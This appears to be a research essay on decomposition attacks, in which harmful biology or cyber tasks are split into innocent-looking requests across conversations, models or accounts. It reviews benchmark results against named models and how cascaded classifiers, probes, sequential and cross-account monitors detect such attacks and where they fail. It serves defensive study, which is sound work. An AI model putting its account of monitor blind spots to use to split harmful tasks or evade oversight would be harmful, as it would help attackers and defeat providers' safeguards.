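The theory behind decomposition attacks goes back to two papers from 2024. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) think that treating safety purely as robustness to jailbreaks gives a false sense of safety, because knowledge is compositional. Someone can work out a blocked answer by combining answers the model does give. Evaluators should therefore measure how much a model's answers help an attacker infer dangerous information, even when no single answer is dangerous.

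In Maya's case this is easy to measure. Picking out one of 16 equally likely possibilities takes four bits of information (log₂ 16 = 4), and each answer gave her one more bit. Her friends could in principle agree never to reveal more than two bits in total. But that limit would also apply to someone who really needed a babysitter, and Glukhov and colleagues likewise conclude that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users. Information is also much harder to measure in biology, because nobody can list all the possibilities in a real project and count how many an answer eliminates.

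*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how an attacker can split a task between models, giving the hard but harmless parts to a well-protected frontier model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model without safeguards. Jones and colleagues used such combinations to produce vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than with either model alone. The frontier model need not produce anything malicious, so it could score perfectly on a refusal test and still contribute to the misuse.

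If this is right, refusals only provide protection at the steps of a task that are both too hard for the weaker model and recognisably harmful. They still help a lot if the difficulty is concentrated in a few steps that are clearly not ordinary research, but much less if it lies in troubleshooting common laboratory methods.

### A benchmark for split requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried to measure this for biology. They point out that existing tests tend to fail in one of two ways. Some tasks are so easy that a weak model without safeguards can already do them, so a strong model adds little. Others are harder but don't trigger refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of a leading set of misuse questions, so an attacker had almost no refusals to get around.

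Brown and colleagues therefore had a model write 4,800 candidate questions. They kept the ones on which several strong models agreed about the answer, which a safety-trained model refused, and which weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions survived, along with some on cybersecurity. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as

uplift = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the protected model's help and r(weak) is the share the weak model gets right alone. In the decomposition attack, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B splits each question into parts, the protected model answers the parts it is willing to answer, and the small model combines them. Every attack could call the protected model at most 12 times per question. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly for four of the seven protected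 models:

| Protected model | Asked directly | Best single-turn jailbreak | Multi-turn attack | Decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

GPT-5 refused nearly all the direct questions and held up fairly well against ordinary jailbreaks, but the decomposition attack, which splits a question into parts, still got half the questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most questions when asked directly, and decomposition did slightly worse against it than a jailbreak. Decomposition thus had the largest advantage over other attacks where those attacks did worst, so a provider that uses them to measure its progress may overestimate it. Refusals still had some effect, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts.

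The 50.6% for GPT-5 overstates its uplift because the questions are multiple choice and the weak model alone did about as well as guessing. With four options, guessing gets 25% right, so the uplift would be roughly 26 percentage points. The test has only 50 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Brown and colleagues kept questions that weak models fail and strong models can answer, so the average uplift across everything an attacker might want to know is probably lower. The answer key rests on agreement between models, so a mistake they share would count as a correct answer.

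As a control, the attack was also tested on harmless questions that a strong model would answer directly, and there splitting the questions lowered accuracy. This makes the result more convincing, because the attacker's gain could otherwise have come simply from calling the strong model many times. Splitting seems to help only when the strong model would refuse the original question.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could detect the attacks. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. An off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

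Stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with earlier ones, did better. A larger model scored 0.71 on separate prompts and 0.86 when given each user's most suspicious prompts together. But attackers who adapted to the monitor could still considerably raise the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate users wrongly flagged). The method also depends on the provider being able to trace all of an attacker's requests to one account.

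### What a sound test measures

In a good multi-step test, experts divide a whole project into milestones, the attacker works on it for a set time, and the experts grade how many milestones the final plan reaches. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* also calls for benchmarks based on the structure of the task. Scores on separate questions are a poor substitute, because a moderate improvement per question can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole project. If a project needs ten pieces of information and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten is about one in 1,000. At 90% each, it is about 35%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real attackers can check answers and try again.

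For comparison, the tester then needs someone equally skilled to attempt the same task with a search engine and a freely available model, but without the protected one. Brown and colleagues' formula also applies here, with milestones in place of questions. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether a transcript shows uplift or only public information, so providers and critics can each interpret it to suit their own case.

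The test should also record how many requests, turns and accounts the attacker used. An attack that needs 500 requests across 50 accounts takes more work than one that needs twelve requests from one account, and it gives the provider other traces to look for.

Finally, the provider's monitors should be running during the test so that the tester can record the time to detect, meaning how far the misuse has gone when a monitor first flags it. A provider could truthfully report that it caught an attack even if the model had already given the attacker most of its help. Suppose an attacker reaches three of ten milestones without the protected model and eight with it, after 40 requests. If the provider flags and suspends the account at request 25, when the attacker has reached five milestones, the model has contributed two milestones instead of five. If the flag comes at request 39, the model has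 already provided nearly all the uplift.

The test must also include honest users, because a monitor that flagged everyone would catch every attacker. These users should be realistic. Brown and colleagues built their harmless users from questions that frontier models almost never refuse. Researchers at a real vaccine laboratory would ask questions much closer to the attacker's, so the monitor would probably make more mistakes in practice.

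Providers can adopt simpler checks sooner. Conley and Chang recommend publishing attack success rates for each type of multi-turn strategy, and reviewing any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models they tested exceeded that threshold. These checks would expose some weaknesses that appear within a conversation, but they would reveal little about decomposition attacks, in which no single conversation has to contain anything harmful.

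### Does splitting a task take an expert?

A common objection is that decomposition attacks require expertise that a novice lacks. To divide a project into harmless questions, you have to know the steps, and someone who knows them has less need of a chatbot.

An attacker can use another model to split the question into parts. Brown and colleagues found that the small model they used to split questions did about as well as guessing when it answered them itself. They also improved its splitting without teaching it any dangerous biology. Breaking a question into parts seems to be a more general skill than knowing the answer.

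This reply holds for single questions, but these experiments don't show that it holds for whole projects. A multiple-choice test provides the question and includes the right answer among the options. A novice with a project has to decide what to ask next and notice when an answer is wrong, and a model that can't answer the questions itself is unlikely to be much help with either. The novice still has to do the laboratory work as well.

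Some specialists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* thought chatbots could be especially dangerous in the hands of trained scientists who understand laboratory work but need help with logistics. This group, which falls between novices and leading experts, may have the most to gain. They could split a task themselves and recognise a bad answer, and a test that recruits only novices would miss them.

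### How much of the evidence concerns biology

The evidence on whole tasks is stronger for cyber misuse than for biology, partly because it is easier to collect. A tester can run a hacking script to see whether it works, but to assess a biological plan they have to rely on expert judgement or have someone carry out a harmless equivalent in a laboratory. Jones and colleagues name no biological tasks when summarising their results.

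Brown and colleagues tested models on biology questions, and the scores correlate strongly with scores on other hard biology benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.94). This shows that the questions measure biological knowledge, but completing a project takes more than knowledge. The newest model they attacked was GPT-5, from August 2025, so their results don't show how well the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would resist the same attacks.

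RAND's study comes closer to testing a whole task. In dialogues with three models from 2024, its researchers obtained accurate guidance for a demanding virology procedure. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The dialogues are good evidence that the models could explain the procedure, but weaker evidence that someone without training could follow the explanation.

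A more direct test would give two groups of people the same harmless laboratory project for several weeks. Both groups would have a search engine and an open model, and one would also have a frontier model with all its safeguards and monitors switched on. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues shows that laboratory studies of AI uplift are feasible. This test would also require giving participants permission to split their requests and recording whether and when the provider noticed.

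## Monitoring a single conversation or account

To catch a multi-step attack while it is under way, a provider has to monitor the conversation as it grows. Running a strong model over every message would be the most thorough method, but it would add heavily to the cost of every answer. Providers therefore use a cascade. A filter that needs little computation checks all traffic, a slower and more accurate model checks what the filter flags, and people review a small part of what remains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about monitors for Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. That system's first layer used little computation to reject the vast majority of negative examples, which left the heavier computation for doubtful cases.

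### From a million exchanges to 500

The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifiers comes from a trial in shadow mode, where the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges (a question and its answer) to the second stage. Out of a million exchanges, the second stage would therefore receive about 55,000 and clear all but about 500.

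The provider can set a low threshold for the first stage because that stage only escalates. A false alarm there uses a little computing time, whereas a false alarm at the second stage blocks someone's answer. A low threshold also reduces the number of harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, which matters because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

The cost depends mostly on the first stage. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, the first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, that cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43, with 77% of it from the first stage. The production version's first stage costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the cascade costs about 0.055. This is roughly an eightfold saving over the earlier version, which matches what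 Cunningham and colleagues report.

OpenAI's fast classifier checks only the topic, while Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attempt to get harmful content. Checking the topic is easier, and it should also escalate the harmless-looking parts of a decomposition attack, because they are still about biology. But it sends every biologist's conversations to the second stage, which uses more compute and creates more opportunities for that stage to make mistakes. Anthropic's filter escalates less traffic, but it requires a harder judgement from the stage that uses the least compute.

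### Reading the model's activations

The first stage of Anthropic's production system is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates harmful content. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

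Training a probe to work during an answer is hard because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Anthropic gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely harmful, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens in training, so a single alarming word doesn't trigger a flag.

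Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's scores than the scores of two classifiers were with each other. This is some evidence of the independence that layered safeguards need, but it comes from recorded attacks. An attacker who knew about both layers could look for an attack that gets past both. For escalated exchanges, the production system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

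Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. That is tolerable in a first stage but would be a serious drawback if the probe could block biology answers by itself.

### Why most flags are wrong

Very few people want to build a biological weapon, so even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people. In an invented example, 10 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are harmful. A first filter flags 90% of the harmful accounts (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A second stage then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

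| | Harmful accounts | Legitimate accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 999,990 | |
| Flagged by the first filter | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | about 8 | about 20 | about 29% |

If p is the share of accounts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

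When very few accounts are harmful (p is tiny), lowering the false-positive rate f helps far more than raising recall r. Perfect recall in the first filter would add one harmful account to the list, while halving its false-positive rate would remove 500 legitimate ones.

The second stage also makes human review practical. If a reviewer needs half an hour per account, checking every account flagged by the first filter would take about 500 hours, while checking those still flagged after the second stage would take about 14. But this depends on the second stage making different mistakes from the first. If the same features cause false flags in both, and the second stage keeps 20% of the first filter's false flags instead of 2%, about 200 legitimate accounts remain flagged and only 4% of flags are correct.

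Rates per exchange are also easy to confuse with rates per account. Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of exchanges. If false flags fell at random, a legitimate user with 1,000 exchanges would have about a 39% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, false flags probably cluster among scientists who work with sensitive subjects, and most users get few or none.

### Rereading the conversation after each request

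Suppose Maya, who wanted to find out about her friends' surprise party, had asked one friend all her questions in a single conversation. A monitor that scores each message separately would not flag a question about babysitting or a closed restaurant. A sequential monitor rescores the whole conversation after each new message, so it can judge the fourth question together with the first three.

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues studied this approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). They split harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and a web browser, into series of innocent-looking requests. The agent part of their dataset contains 582 harmful series, typically of seven requests each, and 583 harmless ones. Their monitor is an ordinary language model with a short prompt. It reads the user's messages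 and the tools' outputs so far and estimates the probability that they serve a malicious goal. They report that such monitors still perform well when the underlying model is cheap, and that mixing in unrelated harmless requests makes an attack harder to recognise.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reran these prompts on newer models. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the simplest prompt caught 94.4% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78.4%. But the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Versions with worked examples gave the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could bring their false positives within the 10% limit.

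Pramod and colleagues tested the effect of unrelated requests by inserting a harmless one into about half of the gaps between harmful ones. Detection rates on Gemma 4 fell by only one to five percentage points. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, because Chen and colleagues had made every second request unrelated, and a patient attacker could add even more.

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message uses more compute as the conversation grows. A conversation of 30 messages with 200 tokens each contains 6,000 tokens, but the monitor processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 93,000 tokens, more than 15 times as many. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the tokens processed. Providers can reduce the compute needed by scoring only after the agent's messages, storing intermediate computations for text the monitor has already read, or using a smaller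 model.

Smaller models do fairly well. When Pramod and colleagues tried their own sequential prompt on several sizes of Qwen3.5, another open model, the 27-billion-parameter version caught 96.9% of harmful conversations and the 2-billion-parameter version caught 88.3%. Asking a monitor to reason step by step before scoring seems less worthwhile. It makes the output ten to a hundred times longer, but raised the simplest prompt's detection rate on Gemma 4 only from 94.4% to 94.9%.

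### Whether the flag comes in time

These detection rates count a flag anywhere in the conversation, even if the agent has already done the damage. Pramod and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure timing as well. They treat a conversation as a sequence of messages, each with a sender, a receiver and some content. A monitor has a view (the messages it can read), a cadence (the points at which it gives a score) and a scoring function. If σₜ is its score at message t and θ is the threshold the provider has chosen, the first flag comes at

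t* = the earliest t in the cadence with σₜ ≥ θ

The flag counts as timely only if it falls within the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal.

In one conversation of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, breaks into a company's system, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag therefore counts only if it comes from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt someone who had not yet done anything harmful, and by message 71 nobody can recall the data. Likewise, a provider can't take back a laboratory protocol that a user has already read.

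The benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations:

| Split | Conversations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, main | 1,165 | A user splits a task into requests; 582 of the tasks are harmful |
| Decomposition, hard | 582 | The same harmful tasks, with unrelated requests mixed in |
| Decomposition, refusal | 1,644 | Copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses partway through |
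| Prompt injection | 2,828 | A malicious instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email; the agent obeys in 1,881 cases |

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows how four of them performed on Gemma 4 while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. "In time" means the first flag fell within the harm window.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: in time | Injection: caught | Injection: in time |
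|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, in the light of the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotations that another model has picked out | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Judging the intent of the whole conversation fails on prompt injection because a monitor that scores the text reacts to the malicious instruction even in harmless conversations, where the agent ignores it. Pramod and colleagues conclude that monitors should judge what the agent does, wherever the harmful instruction came from.

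On decomposition attacks, the best monitor flagged half of the harmful conversations in time. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, and many of those look reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparatory steps, such as drafting a fraudulent message, which they define as coming before the harm begins. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason. The monitor that judged intent also tended to flag the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raises the share it flagged in time from 16.6% to 41.0%. A provider would probably want most of these early flags, so the percentages understate how useful the monitors are.

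In another respect the percentages are too high, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold using the same conversations they tested it on. When they set thresholds on separate data, the monitor that judged actions in context caught an average of 26.0% of decomposition attacks in time, and the one that read only the latest message caught 32.7%. So there is strong evidence that memory helps a monitor catch these attacks, but only weak evidence that it improves the timing.

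In the refusal split, where the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor that judged the whole conversation's intent still flagged 95% of conversations, and the one that judged actions flagged 47%. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives. That is right if a flag ends the conversation, since the refusal has already prevented the harm. But if a flag only adds an account to a list for review, a provider may well want to know about someone who worked towards a harmful request and was refused, because that person may try again.

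The 10% limit on false positives is also far too loose for a first stage, because a monitor at that limit would flag about 100,000 of the million accounts in the invented example. At a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. Monitors like these belong in the second stage, where they would process only conversations escalated by a filter that uses less compute. Their false-positive rate might be higher there, because the benchmark's harmless conversations are ordinary tasks, while the second stage would mostly receive suspicious-looking conversations.

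The benchmark is a rough guide at best for biology. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tool outputs, and the tasks involve email, files and payments more than laboratory questions. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, marked where the harm begins in the decomposition attacks. When a model from a different company marked 40 of the same conversations, it chose exactly the same message in 27. None of the simulated attackers was trying to fool the monitor, so Pramod and colleagues say that a good score doesn't show robustness to an intentional adversary.

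### What an account's history adds

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time loses its earlier evidence whenever the user starts a new one. Account history lets weak signals add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one account in 100,000 is harmful, and that a warning sign is ten times as common in harmful users' conversations as in legitimate users'. After one such sign, the chance that the account is harmful is about one in 10,000. After three it is about one in 100, and after five it is about one in two.

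This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, and often they aren't. A vaccine researcher who triggers a warning on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday for the same reason, so the provider learns little from the fifth warning that it didn't learn from the first. Five warnings of different kinds are more informative than five of the same kind. A reviewer with access to the account's history can also find reasons to clear someone, such as months of consistent work on one legitimate project.

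OpenAI's safety context safeguard combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI tested it with GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. Gradual biological requests pose a similar problem, but good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other. OpenAI can also apply a stricter refusal setting to risky accounts. This is useful when most flags are wrong, because a legitimate user placed under it loses some answers but keeps the account.

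Account history also makes it possible to ban people, and the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure this. During the main red-team exercise, the developer doesn't ban anyone, but tells the testers when it would have. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the effort an attack required for each ban it would have led to. If a new account takes six hours and an attack would have led to four bans, the developer adds 24 hours.

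An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts from the start, so that no single history looks suspicious. Finding such attacks requires a monitor that compares accounts, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

### What zero data retention removes

Zero data retention is an arrangement in which the provider does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. A hospital or drug company might want it because its requests contain patient records or trade secrets.

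Safeguards that run while the model is answering, including both stages of the cascade and the activation probe, can work as before. Sequential monitoring still works within a conversation if the customer's software sends the earlier messages with each new one. But the monitor can't use earlier conversations, because the provider doesn't have them.

Once the service deletes a flagged exchange, reviewers can't read it. The provider also can't search deleted traffic for other uses of a newly discovered jailbreak, or train its classifiers on the attacks they missed.

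If the contract lets the provider keep classifier scores but not the text, the provider can still count how often an account triggers a warning, but nobody could check whether five warnings came from an attacker or a vaccine laboratory. In the invented example, the provider would have a list of 28 accounts, about 20 of them legitimate, and no text to tell them apart. It could either suspend all 28 or leave about eight harmful accounts running. Checking customers carefully before granting them zero data retention would help, but it wouldn't show what an approved customer's staff later ask.

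As a compromise, a provider could keep only the exchanges that the second stage flags. At the rate Anthropic measured, that would be about one exchange in 2,000, so most customers would give up little privacy and reviewers could still examine the flagged exchanges. This would help much less against decomposition attacks, because reviewers would also need the harmless-looking requests, which the provider would already have deleted.

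## Finding misuse spread across many accounts

An attacker can open four accounts and put part of a task in each. Every account's full history then looks innocent, and a more accurate monitor would only classify each account as innocent with more confidence. Maya used the same method when she found out when and where the party was by asking four guests one question each. Her conversation with her brother contains only a question about babysitting, so a monitor that rereads whole conversations wouldn't expose her.

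In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measured this gap for cyberattacks. They built a system in which one model holds the whole objective and agents in separate accounts each carry out a small part. The coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them by directing agents based on the stronger GPT-5.2. A standard monitor, which scores one agent's transcript at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. The agents could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor first flagged them.

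### How the monitor groups requests

To close the gap, Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that compares each new request with earlier ones from all accounts, and does so before the agent continues. It works in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
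3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, where a cluster is a group of similar requests and its centre is a running summary of their embeddings. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the text with its score and discards duplicates.
5. When a cluster holds enough evidence, the system sends its most suspicious entries to a language model. That model judges whether the new request belongs to a joint effort, and allows or refuses it.

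The matching rule in the third step is short. If e is the new request's embedding and c₁, c₂, … are the cluster centres, the nearest cluster is

j* = the j for which e · cⱼ is largest

Here e · cⱼ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The total is high when the lists are alike. The request joins cluster j* if e · cⱼ* is at least τ, a threshold that Brown and colleagues tuned in their experiments. If embeddings had only two numbers, a request at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a centre at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0). It would join the first cluster if τ were 0.9 but start a new one if τ were 0.97.

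Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes much less computing than comparing it with every past transcript. If there are N transcripts, M clusters and d numbers in each embedding, it takes about M × d multiplications instead of N × d. For a million transcripts, 2,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers (invented figures), that is two million multiplications instead of a billion. Regrouping all past traffic after each request would take far more, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of N. But a centre only summarises its cluster, so two related requests can end up in neighbouring clusters.

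The system sends a cluster to the language model if the new request is suspicious by itself, though not enough for an outright refusal, or if several moderate signals have built up. To check for the second condition, it adds the cluster's k highest scores, each of which must exceed a minimum, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose k is 4, the minimum is 0.3 and the threshold is 1.6. Four requests from four accounts, with scores of 0.45, 0.42, 0.41 and 0.38, have a total of 1.66 and trigger a review, although a monitor that refuses at 0.8 would have let each of them through. Brown and colleagues instruct the reviewing model to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

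### What it caught

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in recorded traffic from harmless agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. They ran the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference in their results should mostly reflect the added memory.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
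|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter threshold | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for the stateful monitor, which caught the same share of campaigns while refusing fewer than half as many harmless conversations. The differences in recall are smaller. With 50 attacks, the gap between 65.8% and 55% is five or six campaigns. A campaign also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker's other accounts keep working.

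With 100 times as much harmless traffic, detection came about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful turns instead of 37.2. Some of this improvement may come from catching more campaigns, because Brown and colleagues score a missed campaign as if it were detected at its end. Most requests need only a score and a lookup, so the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as background traffic grows very large. One likely reason is that harmless entries crowd out the attack. Suppose the reviewing model receives only a cluster's ten most suspicious entries, the cluster contains five attack entries, and one in 100 harmless entries looks more suspicious than those five. In a cluster with 100 harmless entries, about one ranks above the attack, so the model receives all five attack entries. In a cluster with 10,000, about 100 rank above it,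 so the model receives none.

Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Even at the stricter threshold, the monitor would flag 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, much too many to block automatically. A provider could use it to choose cases for a further check, but would then lose some of the benefit of stopping an attack while it is under way.

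### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and reset the monitor's memory, which gave them far more information than a real attacker would have.

Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses. An attacker could get related requests sorted into different clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long, which caused false positives. In response, they made the monitor consult several related clusters at once, remove duplicates and rank the remaining entries by how suspicious they were. They say that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still complete part of a task.

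In the red-team exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, although nobody had designed it to. It could do this because people developing a jailbreak try many variants and reuse them under new user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation stopped helping fairly early. For a provider, catching jailbreaks this way could matter as much as catching distributed tasks. A cluster of similar failed attempts from a dozen new accounts may reveal a jailbreak while its author is still working on it, which would shorten response time by speeding up discovery.

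### What would differ in biology

These attacks were all cybersecurity exercises, and misuse would probably be harder to find in biology. Brown and colleagues' method relies on similarities that the parts of a task inherit from a shared objective. The parts of a hacking task may all concern the same computer system, but the parts of a biological project may share only a laboratory method that thousands of honest researchers also use. Maya's questions about babysitting and a Thai restaurant would not fall into the same cluster.

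In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to group requests by purpose instead of topic. They train an embedding model to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when the parts cover different subjects. On its own, this model would also group honest users who ask about related things, so a second, untrained model checks a request before the system escalates it. *TwinGate* uses no account information. In simulated traffic, it detected more than 76% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

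That false-positive rate is much lower than in Brown and colleagues' tests, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The harmful tasks came from public safety benchmarks, and the same three models split up both the training tasks and the test tasks. A biologist would divide a real project differently, so the 76% may not apply to real projects.

A cyber campaign can involve hundreds of automated actions in an afternoon, while someone planning a laboratory project might ask 40 useful questions in six months. A rule that requires several suspicious entries in one cluster may never flag the laboratory project. The provider would also have to keep entries for months, and in the red-team exercise, keeping ambiguous entries too long produced false positives.

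*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a different way to detect attacks carried out slowly. The system keeps a checklist for each user ID. Experts divide each kind of attack into components, and the system ticks off a component once the model has supplied it to that user. Ticks never expire, so months of harmless conversation can't offset them, and the system flags a user who has collected a set fraction of any attack's components. In Isak and Dressman's own attack tests, which covered a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, splitting a task over separate sessions doubled the average success rate, from 18.7% for a single prompt to 37.4%.

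*Magnet* assumes that the attacker stays with one user ID, so it would need a way to link accounts before it could help here. The permanent ticks would also cause trouble in biology, because a vaccine laboratory that has used a model for three years might have collected most of the components of something dangerous through ordinary work.

A slow project does give the provider more time to detect it. Brown and colleagues had to make their monitor fast because a cyberattack can be over within hours. A provider looking for a six-month biology project could run a slower, more thorough comparison every night. It couldn't take back answers already given, but it could withhold further answers and alert the authorities before the laboratory work was finished.

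### When honest users look the same

Legitimate researchers can also look coordinated when they aren't, such as when a class gets the same assignment or an outbreak leads hundreds of virologists to ask the same questions in one week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies this problem for a different kind of misuse, in which people use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy of it. The conclusion, which applies more widely, is that a monitor can pick out a campaign only when the campaign looks more unusual than every cluster of honest users that week.

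Khilar gives a simple limit for the worst case. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some group of honest users sends requests that are statistically identical to the campaign's. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

chance of catching the campaign in a given week ≤ α / π

If honest biologists form such a group every second week and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 2% of the time (0.01 / 0.5). If they form one in only one week in 50, the limit rises to 50%. A provider could estimate this frequency from its own traffic, without waiting for an attack.

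If the campaign differs even slightly from honest use, watching for longer makes it easier to detect. Khilar applies a standard statistical result that a monitor adding up evidence from week to week needs about ln(1/α) / D weeks on average, where D measures how much the campaign changes the look of a typical week. With α at 1%, the numerator is about 4.6, so detection takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5 and nearly two years if D is 0.05. A slow biology project gives the monitor more weeks to work with, but if it involves only a few requests a week, D will be small.

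In tests on real chat traffic, Khilar's monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks with about 2% false alarms, while monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none. But the attacker's accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that caught much while keeping false alarms low, and 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up only 0.05%.

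*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) concludes that if a provider cannot link an attacker's accounts to one another, this kind of monitoring cannot reliably stop a persistent attacker without also blocking too many legitimate users.

### Linking accounts to people

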